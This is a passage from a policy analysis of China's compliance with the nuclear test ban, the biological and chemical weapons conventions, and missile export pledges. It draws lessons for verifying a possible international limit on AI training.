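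But China may still have had more to learn from testing after it finished its planned series. Deng and Yu recommended hurrying because they expected a deadline, and without one their successors would probably have wanted more tests. Until June 1996, China also tried to keep peaceful nuclear explosions legal, which suggests it was still interested in nuclear explosions, though it may only have been stalling.

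No secret deal has come to light to support another suggestion, that the United States won China's signature by promising technical help. The idea isn't absurd, because in the 1990s American weapons laboratories worked with their Chinese counterparts on protecting nuclear materials and on verification, and in early 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed export controls on powerful computers, which can help to simulate explosions. But the new export rules treated India and Pakistan in much the same way, and neither signed. The laboratory programme collapsed at the end of the decade after American accusations of Chinese spying, and Congress tightened the computer rules. If China had stopped testing in return for help, it would then have had an excuse to resume, but it kept its moratorium.

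American pressure probably played some part. A former Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had put "great pressure" on China during the talks and had forced Britain to stop testing. He did not mention any reward. The pressure is hard to separate from Johnston's explanation because much of it was public criticism.

China's behavior after 1996 is a better test of the explanations than its signing of the treaty. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Either event would have given China a plausible reason to resume testing, and it did not openly do so. It might have if it had badly needed more data. But its restraint alone doesn't show whether it cared about its image or was satisfied with its weapons, since either would have made it hesitate.

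The most likely answer combines the two. China had completed its most urgent tests, so it could tolerate the ban, and refusing would then have hurt its reputation more than further tests were worth. To show that reputation alone was enough, Johnston would need a case where China gave up something it still urgently wanted. Internal records of what the weapon designers asked for in 1995 and 1996 might settle the question, but China has not released them.

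### Why China has not ratified

China says it supports the treaty and wants it to enter into force. More than a decade ago, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the government had submitted the treaty to the legislature for ratification. The legislature, which follows the Party leadership, has still not approved it.

China has cooperated in other ways. It donated two detectors for radioactive gases to an inspection exercise in 2014. The first monitoring station on Chinese soil was certified only in December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty. In October 2025, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China had made progress on getting its stations certified, according to Global Times (2025).

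China could ratify the treaty and win praise for it without immediately facing inspections. The treaty's obligations would not apply until all 44 required countries had ratified, and nine still have to, including the United States, India, Pakistan and North Korea. China's decision not to ratify so far suggests that it sees ratification as something to trade, above all for American ratification, or that it wants to keep the option of testing.

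The United States has given China little reason to hurry to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The first Trump administration said in 2018 that it would not seek ratification, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. An AI treaty that required both China and the United States to ratify could stall in the same way, with each waiting for the other.

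### The Lop Nur allegations

As a signatory, China already has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and an actual nuclear test would almost certainly breach that duty. American doubts about China's compliance became public in August 2019, when the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018 but did not conclude that China had violated the treaty (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

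The wording matters because the treaty allows some experiments with nuclear material. The negotiating countries understood the ban to cover any explosion, however small, with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that grows with each step. A laboratory can still use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium as long as no such reaction starts. From outside, it is very hard to tell a permitted experiment from a tiny forbidden test.

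On 6 February 2026 the State Department's senior arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, went much further, telling a meeting in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also said that China had used decoupling, which means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less.

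Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, put the event at 09:18 GMT and its magnitude at about 2.75. He said there was very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian group that explains earthquake science to the public, notes that a station in Kazakhstan, more than 700 kilometres from Lop Nur, recorded the signal. Yeaw compared the signal with past explosions and earthquakes and said it did not look like mining, which usually involves a string of blasts.

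The international monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, could not confirm this. It said its network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart, although locations for such weak signals are imprecise. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Both events were far below that level, and the CTBTO said it could not tell from its data alone what had caused them.

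Would a muffled nuclear test produce a signal that small? Seismologists often estimate the yield of an underground explosion in hard rock with the formula

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of a little over five tonnes if the explosion was unmuffled. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. In that case, the real yield would be between 100 and 220 tonnes. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from much larger explosions, but it fits the American claim. The magnitude fits a few tonnes of conventional explosive equally well.

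A decoupled test would also have been difficult. Kitov (2026) calculates in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. A spherical cavity works best. In experiments with conventional explosives, long cavities like tunnels reduced the signal by a factor of only five to ten. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. China tested at Lop Nur in granite and similar rock, which seals a cavity less well than thick salt.

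Independent seismologists have not shared Yeaw's confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, found a signal from the region at 09:18. Its compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Explosions often show that pattern, but so do some earthquakes, especially when only one good station records them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

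Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method, which compares faint signals with recordings of known events nearby. The search covered a large area around Lop Nur and found 30 small events, none of which Kitov identified as a nuclear test. Twenty of them happened between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial work. The alleged test falls within those hours. A computer detected these events and no analyst has checked them, but they show that small tremors are common in the region.

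Satellite imagery is equally inconclusive. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no significant change at the northern tunnels between late March and 25 June 2020, but a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible. Seismologists can identify larger events much more reliably. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site resembled earlier earthquakes more than past nuclear tests.

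The United States may have secret intelligence that strengthens its case. The Polish institute PISM (2026) notes that members of Congress with access to the Biden-era assessments have not disputed them, and takes this as a sign that the analysts were confident. But it also says that the analysts could have mistaken a large conventional blast or a permitted experiment for a nuclear test. A secret test is possible, but the public evidence is not enough to call it likely.

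China calls the accusation "completely groundless" and says that Washington invented it as a pretext for resuming its own tests. The timing makes that charge somewhat plausible. Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before accusing China. But the accusation could still be true even if Washington had a political motive for publishing it.

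China has also made the dispute harder to settle. According to the Star Tribune, Yeaw said that in talks China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own test site in Nevada. Data from closer stations would help clear China if it is innocent. The refusal is consistent with guilt, but also with China's long-standing habit of hiding military sites from a stronger rival.

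If China did test, it probably wanted information about new designs. The 2012 report found that explosions under 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help improve warhead designs or prove that a compact one works. A secret test would therefore weaken the argument that China had all the data it needed in 1996. It would partly support Johnston, because a government that hides a test still cares about its image. But it would also mean that this concern had led China only to appear to comply.

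### The latest statements

Both governments have since made accusations while keeping in quiet contact. In February 2026, China urged all five recognised nuclear powers to renew their commitment to a testing moratorium. In July, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked the thirtieth anniversary of China's own moratorium by praising its "restraint, reliability, and responsibility", but gave no sign that Beijing planned to ratify the test ban. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration had been holding quiet talks with China about its nuclear arsenal and compliance with the ban.

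On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the experiment aimed to improve detection of small nuclear blasts. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) links it directly to the allegations against China. The results could make a future secret test riskier for Beijing.

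A week later CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities, and that China had raised the idea first (relayed in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026). Reuters could not confirm the report. *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) ("US media: China and the US are discussing possible visits to each other's nuclear facilities"), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, adds that the officials had also discussed test sites. It stresses that the contacts were informal and that China still rejects three-way arms talks with the United States and Russia.

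If China did propose the visits, it may be more willing to open sensitive sites than its record suggests, at least when the other side opens comparable ones and China chooses what to show. The visits would still give much less access than the treaty requires. CTBT inspectors could take their own measurements and, with the council's approval, drill for radioactive debris, which might remain for years after an explosion. A guided tour of Lop Nur would probably not reveal what happened in June 2020.

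## What has China done about biological and chemical weapons?

China belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, each of which bans an entire class of weapon. The BWC has no inspectors. The CWC's inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), have visited Chinese chemical plants several hundred times, though no inspector has searched a Chinese nuclear test site under the test ban. China's record under the two conventions therefore gives some idea of what inspection changes and when Beijing will tolerate it.

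| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| China became a party | 1984 | 1997 |
| China's account of its past | No offensive programme | A small programme, since dismantled |
| Routine inspections in China | None | Several hundred |
| Search of a suspected site | No right to one | On request, unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it |

### Joining a treaty without inspectors

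The BWC lets laboratories grow dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes, such as making vaccines. A fermenter that produces vaccine can also produce anthrax, so whether a laboratory is violating the treaty depends largely on what its owners intend. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

China acceded to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on 15 November 1984, more than nine years after it took effect. China complained at the time that the treaty did not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, had no effective means of verification and lacked strong sanctions. The criticism was fair, but the lack of verification also made the treaty easy to join, because China did not have to admit inspectors.

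In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures. China has submitted one every year since 1989, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), although the ministry gives the starting year as 1988 on another page. The declarations cover disease outbreaks, high-security laboratories, biodefence research and vaccine factories. China has a better filing record than many members, but nobody checks what the declarations contain. Since 1991 the forms have also covered past offensive programmes, and China has never declared one.

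### What the United States alleges

The US State Department publishes a yearly report on whether other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. In several editions, the department has accused China of breaching the BWC, but its wording has changed a good deal.

In 2005 the US State Department found that China kept "some elements of an offensive BW capability in violation of its BWC obligations", according to NTI's *China Biological Overview*. The department was less certain about the past, writing that "indications suggest" China had an offensive programme before it joined the BWC in 1984. By 2012 it was reporting research with both civilian and military uses, without concluding that China had done anything the treaty prohibits.

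According to The Washington Times (2022), the 2022 report stated that China had carried out offensive biological work until 1987 and had failed to disclose its full extent, but said only that current dual-use activities "raise concerns". The BWC bound China from November 1984, so offensive work that continued until 1987 would have broken it for more than two years.

Recent reports have focused on military research. In April 2024 the department pointed to work on marine toxins, as NTI notes. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department said a year later that the Chinese military had continued research on biology and toxins with potential military applications, and was using AI to help. Armies also study toxins to detect them and treat victims, and the department has not published evidence that rules out a defensive purpose.

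China denies all the allegations. It told the 1991 review conference that its policy was not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and a 2021 biosecurity law bans them. But China has been reluctant to discuss the details. Chinese officials missed a video meeting about the American concerns, citing technical problems. The Washington Times (2021) describes this as the first such refusal in four years. They refused again the following year. China has also made accusations of its own, demanding that the United States explain the biological laboratories it supports abroad.

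Without inspections, nobody has shown whether China complies with the BWC. American intelligence is a poor substitute because it has been wrong about biological weapons before. Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet programme until scientists defected from it, and the United States described mobile germ laboratories in Iraq before the 2003 invasion that did not exist.

The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 showed how little outsiders can do without a right of access. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that the virus was not a biological weapon, but they disagreed about whether it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. No treaty required China to accept further investigation, and that July it rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second stage that would have included audits of the city's laboratories.

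### What China resisted in the protocol talks

From 1995 to 2001, BWC members negotiated a protocol that would have added checks to the treaty. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, hosted visits and faced investigations if others suspected a breach. China took part throughout but tried to narrow most of the provisions that would have brought foreigners into Chinese facilities.

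Negotiators disagreed about which production plants countries would have to declare. Wilson (1999), in *Strengthening the BWC*, reports that China wanted to include only those working at Biosafety Level 3, the second-highest level of containment. This rule was clear, and China apparently reasoned that a government making weapons would want at least that much protection. Western negotiators answered that earlier weapons programmes had operated without any formal containment. They also noticed that most Level 3 facilities were in the West, so Western countries would have had to make most of the declarations. China seems to have thought this appropriate, since the West had most of the resources for a weapons programme.

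Visits were harder to settle. Western governments wanted a right to visit a site if a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, while China, Iran and others preferred to deal with undeclared sites through consultation. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise. A country would have 30 days to answer questions in writing, and meetings would follow. The head of the new organisation could then suggest that the country offer a visit. If the country made no offer within 21 days, the governing council could order a visit by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. China still objected to the visits, as well as to the draft's rules for launching investigations (Rissanen, 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*).

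China was also nervous about investigations of disease outbreaks. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. If something similar happened again, investigators might want to trace the outbreak from the victims to the laboratory. China, India, Iran and Pakistan worried that this would quickly get investigators into sensitive facilities.

China wanted much more openness about other countries' pasts. Japan had attacked Chinese cities with plague and other diseases during the Second World War and experimented on prisoners. China therefore wanted members to declare offensive programmes going back to 1925, which would have covered Japan's, but Tóth's draft went back only to 1946.

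China's other main demand was about trade. The Australia Group is an informal club of mostly Western governments that coordinate their controls on exports that could be used to make chemical and biological weapons. China regarded it as discriminatory and wanted the protocol to replace it with rules negotiated by all members. Its ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, said that the talks would finish on time only if negotiators dealt properly with export controls. Western governments refused to give up the group. China has since moved towards it, holding regular consultations from 2006 and bringing its chemical export controls into line with the group's lists, according to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, but it has still not joined. If China raised American chip controls in talks on an AI limit, the biological case suggests that its opening demand might not be final.

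China never had to decide whether to sign the protocol, because the talks collapsed after the United States rejected it. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* (Whitehair and Brugger) describes how the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced the rejection on 25 July 2001. Washington argued that the checks would not catch a country determined to cheat and would endanger trade secrets and biodefence work.

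Some defenders of the American decision say the talks would have failed anyway, because several countries were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the treaty. They may be right, but China was not the only country resisting inspectors. Wilson writes that many American positions were close to those of China and India. The United States had the largest biodefence programme and a huge biotechnology industry, so it expected to receive a large share of any random visits. Both governments had valuable laboratories that they did not want foreigners to see, and they now feel the same way about their AI companies.

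### Support for verification since 2001

Ever since, China has called for the protocol negotiations to restart. In an essay in UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), Fujian Li and Yizhe Li of China Foreign Affairs University call a legally binding verification mechanism the only viable way to address doubts about compliance. The university trains Chinese diplomats, and the essay follows the official position closely.

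Beijing has given up very little by offering this support, because it could call for inspectors knowing that Washington was likely to block them. SIPRI reports that in 2021 the United States said it would oppose any new calls that did not address the problems that had prevented agreement twenty years earlier. The Chinese essay recommends genetic sequencing to trace the source of an outbreak and AI to spot irregular research. It does not discuss who could visit a Chinese laboratory or on what grounds, the questions China argued about when the talks were serious.

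The latest attempt to strengthen the BWC began in December 2022, when its members set up a working group. China submitted a paper urging the group to concentrate on verification. A session meant to finish the work ended in December 2025, when delegates had agreed on about half the draft report (CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025)). By the end of the August 2026 session, they had agreed on 93.5 percent of it, including passages they had accepted only informally.

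China has not been the main obstacle in these talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. On the first day of the August session, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the verification text. It also wanted to remove a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists that China had promoted. China had already agreed to drop the word "endorse" from that sentence and said it could go no further than "acknowledge".

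The final session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block the report. If the group fails to agree, governments are no longer bound by the passages they have already accepted. If it succeeds, the draft provides for another working group to discuss what form verification might take, but not for inspectors.

The world has one way to investigate an alleged biological attack. Since 1987 the UN Secretary-General has been able to send experts to look into reported uses of chemical or biological weapons. China has nominated experts and laboratories for this work, and led tests of laboratories' skills in 2022 and 2024. In October 2026 it joined Russia and sixteen other countries in calling for a review of the procedures, according to 闫 (2026) in *中俄等18国发表联合声明* ("18 countries including China and Russia issue joint statement"). The procedures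 have changed little since 1990, so there is a reasonable case for revising them. Western governments may still be suspicious, because several thought an earlier Russian proposal on investigations would undermine the Secretary-General's powers.

### Accepting chemical inspectors

China signed the CWC on 13 January 1993, the day it opened for signature. It ratified on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the treaty took effect.

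The treaty required members to declare any chemical weapons they owned and every factory that had made them since 1946. China declared three former production facilities and said it had destroyed a small arsenal before ratifying. In the late 1980s, Chinese officials had told other governments that China neither possessed nor produced chemical weapons. Both statements could be true if China had ended its programme by then, but it had not disclosed the programme before the declaration. Albania later found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, that China had apparently supplied in the 1970s.

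The sharpest difference between China's behaviour under the two treaties is that it has admitted to a past chemical weapons programme but denies having had a biological one. This may be because inspectors could discover a false chemical declaration, whereas a false biological declaration is much less likely to be caught. China may also have had no biological programme to admit.

Most OPCW inspections are of ordinary industry. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. The first contains warfare agents and some of their immediate ingredients, and the others contain chemicals with wider commercial uses. Factories that make or use more than a set amount of these chemicals must declare it, and inspectors arrive with a few days' notice to look at equipment and records and, if they choose, take samples. The company can protect trade secrets by covering equipment or restricting access if it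 shows in another way that it is complying. China has the world's largest chemical industry and is one of the countries that inspectors visit most. In May 2012 the Chinese government and the OPCW jointly hosted a training course at the Chinese army's Institute of Chemical Defence in Beijing, according to NTI's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012).

These inspections provide good evidence about the plants China has declared, but much less about any it might have hidden. To check for hidden plants, the treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours. That rule is much stricter than the one China accepted in the nuclear test ban, where an inspection needs 30 votes in favour. It is also stricter than the rule in Tóth's biological draft, which would have required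 a majority to approve investigating a suspected facility.

China was clearly reluctant to accept challenge inspections. When it ratified the convention, it declared that members must not abuse them and that it opposed any use of verification that endangered its sovereignty and security. It had a recent grievance from the summer of 1993, when the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and pressed other governments to keep it out of port. China eventually agreed to a search in Saudi Arabia with American advisers present. The searchers found no such chemicals, and the United States refused to apologise. Chinese officials could take this as proof that false intelligence might be used against them, although the search also cleared the ship.

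China still ratified the CWC four years later. But no government requested a challenge inspection, the most intrusive kind, in the treaty's first 25 years, so China has only had to accept routine inspections.

### Chemical disputes

The known disputes over China's compliance are fairly small. NTI describes one about a pharmaceutical factory that produced a Schedule 1 chemical without declaring it. The chemical may have existed only briefly, as a step in making something else, but NTI says China should still have declared it. This looks more like a disagreement over reporting than evidence of a weapons programme.

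The State Department has raised a more serious concern in recent years, saying that it cannot certify China's compliance because of research into drugs that could incapacitate people. As with the toxin research, a military laboratory could be studying such drugs either to protect against them or to use them. A challenge inspection might help settle the matter, but the United States has not asked for one. A request could expose American intelligence sources, and would embarrass the United States if the inspectors found nothing.

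In May 1997, a month after China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals for exports that helped Iran's chemical weapons programme, but said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. Even if China's leaders intended to comply fully, they had to control many chemical traders, some of whom had commercial reasons to ignore the rules.

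### The weapons Japan left behind

China had an unusual reason to want the CWC. Japanese forces used poison gas in China between 1937 and 1945, and when they retreated they buried or dumped chemical shells, with estimates ranging from several hundred thousand to two million. Some of the shells still leak. In August 2003, construction workers in the north-eastern city of Qiqihar dug up drums of mustard agent, which killed one person and injured more than forty.

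During the negotiations, China pressed for a rule on abandoned chemical weapons. The treaty requires a country that abandoned such weapons on another's territory after 1925 to pay for destroying them and to supply the experts and equipment. Accepting inspections therefore also gave China a legal claim against Japan that it could not easily have obtained elsewhere.

Japan has been slow to meet the obligation. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that, by China's count, Japan has missed its deadlines four times, and the current plan runs out in 2027. At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, China held a side event on the delays for delegates from more than 40 countries. China complained that Japan had cut the budget for the work by 22 percent that year while increasing its defence spending. Some of the delay is because many of the weapons are hard to find and dangerous to move. The white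 paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, November 2025) still lists abandoned chemical weapons among the unresolved problems of the past.

### Why China let one set of inspectors in

Japan's weapons were probably not enough on their own to persuade China to open its chemical industry. The treaty also required other countries to give up far more than China did. China had only a small programme to declare, whereas Russia and the United States, both stronger powers, together declared about 70,000 tonnes of chemical agent and have since destroyed all of it under international supervision.

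Staying out of the CWC would have been expensive for China. From 2000, the treaty banned members from trading the chemicals on its second schedule with non-members, and China was building an export economy and could not afford to lose those markets. The BWC has no such penalty. An AI agreement could copy the CWC's trade ban by restricting sales of advanced chips to countries outside the agreement, but the threat would be weaker against China, which already faces American restrictions on those chips. A credible promise to lift those restrictions would probably be more persuasive.

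Chemical inspections were also easier to accept. Inspectors can test for a known list of substances, and a paint factory can usually show that it isn't making nerve agent without revealing how it makes its paint. Biological inspections would be harder because a laboratory can grow a small sample into a dangerous quantity within days and destroy it just as quickly. Inspectors would need to see more of the laboratory's research to judge what its staff were trying to do. Inspectors checking a cap on AI training might face a similar problem in a data centre, depending on how much they could learn without seeing the model itself.

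The chemical case therefore offers limited encouragement to supporters of an AI limit. It shows that China will let foreign inspectors into commercially sensitive sites, under a procedure it cannot veto, if other powers accept the same rules and China gets something in return.

But the CWC banned weapons that China could do without. Gas is unreliable in the wind and does relatively little to troops with masks and protective suits, and by 1997 China had a nuclear deterrent. Germs are even harder to control on a battlefield, and the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary. Not all generals thought such weapons were useless, as the vast Soviet programme shows. Still, China's leaders could give them up without expecting to lose a war or fall behind economically. They see AI as important to both their armed forces and their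 economy, so a cap on it would require them to give up something they badly want as well as open valuable facilities.

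## What has China done about missile rules and limits on its own arsenal?

China could give up poison gas without much harm to its security. Limits on missile sales and nuclear weapons are harder for it to accept, because missile sales kept parts of its arms industry in business in the 1980s and nuclear weapons deter the United States. Beijing made a series of promises about missile exports under American pressure, then interpreted several of them so narrowly that the trade continued in another form. It has never accepted a limit on the number of its own nuclear weapons.

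### Rules written without China

In April 1987 the United States and six allies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement to restrict missile exports. It concentrates on missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. Members have a strong presumption against selling complete missiles that meet both thresholds. They decide case by case whether to export most of the components and materials listed in an annex. The MTCR is not a treaty and has no inspectors or penalties of its own. However, a 1990 American law generally requires the president to impose sanctions on foreign companies that sell restricted missile technology, even if their governments never joined the MTCR.

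A missile flies farther with a lighter load, so the thresholds were easy to dispute. China advertised its M-11 missile as carrying 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres and argued that it fell just outside the rules. Washington thought the rules covered the M-11 because it could fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram load.

*Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), by Evan Medeiros, who later advised President Obama on Asia, gives the fullest account of why Chinese officials disliked the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The founders had negotiated it in secret, and China heard of it unofficially only after agreeing to its first big missile sale. The MTCR covered missiles but not strike aircraft, which can also deliver nuclear bombs and which the United States sold in large numbers. This hurt China more than its rivals because missiles were one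 of the few weapons that Chinese companies could sell competitively. Washington also supplied Trident nuclear missiles to Britain while objecting to much less capable Chinese exports. President Yang Shangkun quoted a Chinese saying, "Only magistrates are allowed to set fires," to describe this double standard.

The complaint about aircraft was partly justified. A modern bomber is more accurate than the missiles China was selling, although a ballistic missile arrives within minutes and is much harder to stop. But it was a reason to control aircraft too, and China used it to defend selling missiles. Other countries that had no part in writing the rules, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, joined anyway. The MTCR grew from eight members in 1989 to more than thirty by 2001.

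### What China sold, and what it promised

In March 1988 American officials discovered that China had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 missiles, which have a range of 2,650 kilometres and were originally built to carry nuclear warheads. The sale reportedly brought Poly-Technologies, a company run by the Chinese military, about $3 billion for missiles that the army was about to retire. It also helped China win diplomatic recognition from Saudi Arabia, which switched from Taiwan to Beijing in 1990. Medeiros reports that the Communist Party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, personally approved the sale.

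Over the next twelve years, Washington repeatedly paid for Chinese promises of restraint.

| Date | What China promised | What the United States gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | No more medium-range missiles for the Middle East | Permission for Chinese rockets to launch American satellites | Chinese companies offered newer missiles to Syria and Pakistan |
| February 1992 | To follow the MTCR guidelines | An end to the 1991 sanctions | M-11 missiles reached Pakistan in November |
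| October 1994 | No exports of ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | An end to the 1993 sanctions | Exports shifted to parts and production equipment |
| June 1998 | No help for nuclear-capable missiles in India or Pakistan | A public statement that it did not support Taiwan's independence | Help for Pakistan increased within months |
| November 2000 | No help for nuclear-capable missiles anywhere, and published export rules | A waiver of sanctions and new satellite licences | New sanctions in 2001; export rules in 2002 |

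The first promise was too vague to hold China to. The American defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said that China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, had made the promise to him privately in Beijing, and that he was "fully satisfied" with it. But neither side had defined "medium-range", and Chinese companies were already marketing two new missiles, the M-9, with a range of 600 kilometres, and the shorter-range M-11.

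In June 1991 President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for exporting M-11 missile technology to Pakistan, and blocked sales of fast computers and satellites. Deng had reason to settle because China was isolated after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and he wanted foreign capital and technology to revive his economic reforms. That November, China promised Secretary of State James Baker in Beijing that it would follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and it confirmed the promise in a letter the following February.

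The Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, had insisted on changing "will observe" to "intends to observe". Baker later wrote that Qian seemed to be allowing for the possibility that someone in China's defence industry would cheat. Baker had told Congress that the promise covered the M-11, but years later acknowledged that it probably did not.

China cancelled its plan to sell M-9 missiles to Syria. Then, in September 1992, Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, although the United States had promised ten years earlier to gradually reduce its arms sales to the island. Two months later, according to a former CIA official, China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Medeiros thinks the shipment was probably retaliation, and in Beijing's view Washington had broken its promise first.

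The Clinton administration responded with new sanctions in August 1993, and a senior Chinese diplomat said that China would have to reconsider its commitment to the MTCR. The two governments agreed new terms only in October 1994, after Clinton had stopped making China's trade status depend on its human rights record. The new terms closed the gap that the M-11 had exposed by covering any missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever range its maker advertised. They were stricter than the MTCR in one respect, because China promised to ban exports of these missiles, while MTCR members commit only to a presumption that they will refuse them. A Carnegie Endowment chronology (2001) uses the same phrase, "to end sanctions", to introduce both this pledge and the one from 1992.

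China largely stopped exporting complete missiles of this class, but its companies kept selling parts, materials and production equipment. In 1995 Chinese officials told the United States for the first time that China's promise to follow the MTCR guidelines did not cover the annex, which lists those items. China also helped Pakistan build a factory to make its own version of the M-11. In some ways the factory was worse than a shipment of missiles, because Pakistan could keep producing them after China left.

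China made further promises at the presidential summits of 1997 and 1998. In 1997 it agreed to cancel its remaining deliveries of anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran, even though the MTCR didn't cover them because their range was too short. It had delivered about 150 of the 400 that Iran had ordered. The Chinese military and arms industry objected, but President Jiang Zemin wanted a successful visit to Washington and private assurances about Taiwan. The 1998 promise on South Asia did not last. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which gave China a reason to strengthen Pakistan, and relations with Washington collapsed when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

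China made its most precise pledge in November 2000. It publicly committed to the 300-kilometre and 500-kilogram thresholds without naming the MTCR (Scoblic, 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). It also promised to require licences for missile technology and to consider who would use the exports. In return, Washington waived sanctions for past sales to Pakistan and Iran and resumed licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. The waiver would not cover future transfers, according to the American statement published by the Acronym Institute.

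Within a year the two sides were arguing again. Chinese officials said the deal did not apply to contracts signed before November 2000. Washington disagreed, and in September 2001 it imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for supplying missile parts to Pakistan. *China Issues Missile Export Controls* (Gordon, 2002) reports that China published its missile export rules on 25 August 2002, almost two years after promising them. The delay stood out because, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, China had been building up its other export controls since 1994.

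### The membership bid of 2004

In 1998 the United States drafted an offer to support Chinese membership of the MTCR, together with more satellite launches, if Beijing would adopt strict export controls and stop assisting missile programmes in Iran and elsewhere. China turned it down. By 2004 China had export rules and applied to join, but the members decide by consensus, and they did not admit it because some doubted that it enforced those rules. Their doubts were reasonable given China's record over the previous decade, but the decision meant that other governments still expected China to follow rules that it had no vote in changing.

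American sanctions on Chinese companies and traders have continued since. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman, with using front companies to evade sanctions while supplying Iran's missile programme, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest, but he remained free in China. Washington imposed sanctions on several Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme in 2023 and 2024, and on companies that had helped Iran obtain ingredients for rocket fuel in 2025. Beijing calls such sanctions illegal because the United Nations has not authorised them. According to press reports, Saudi Arabia bought a newer Chinese missile, the DF-21, in 2007, which would be hard to reconcile with the 1994 promise.

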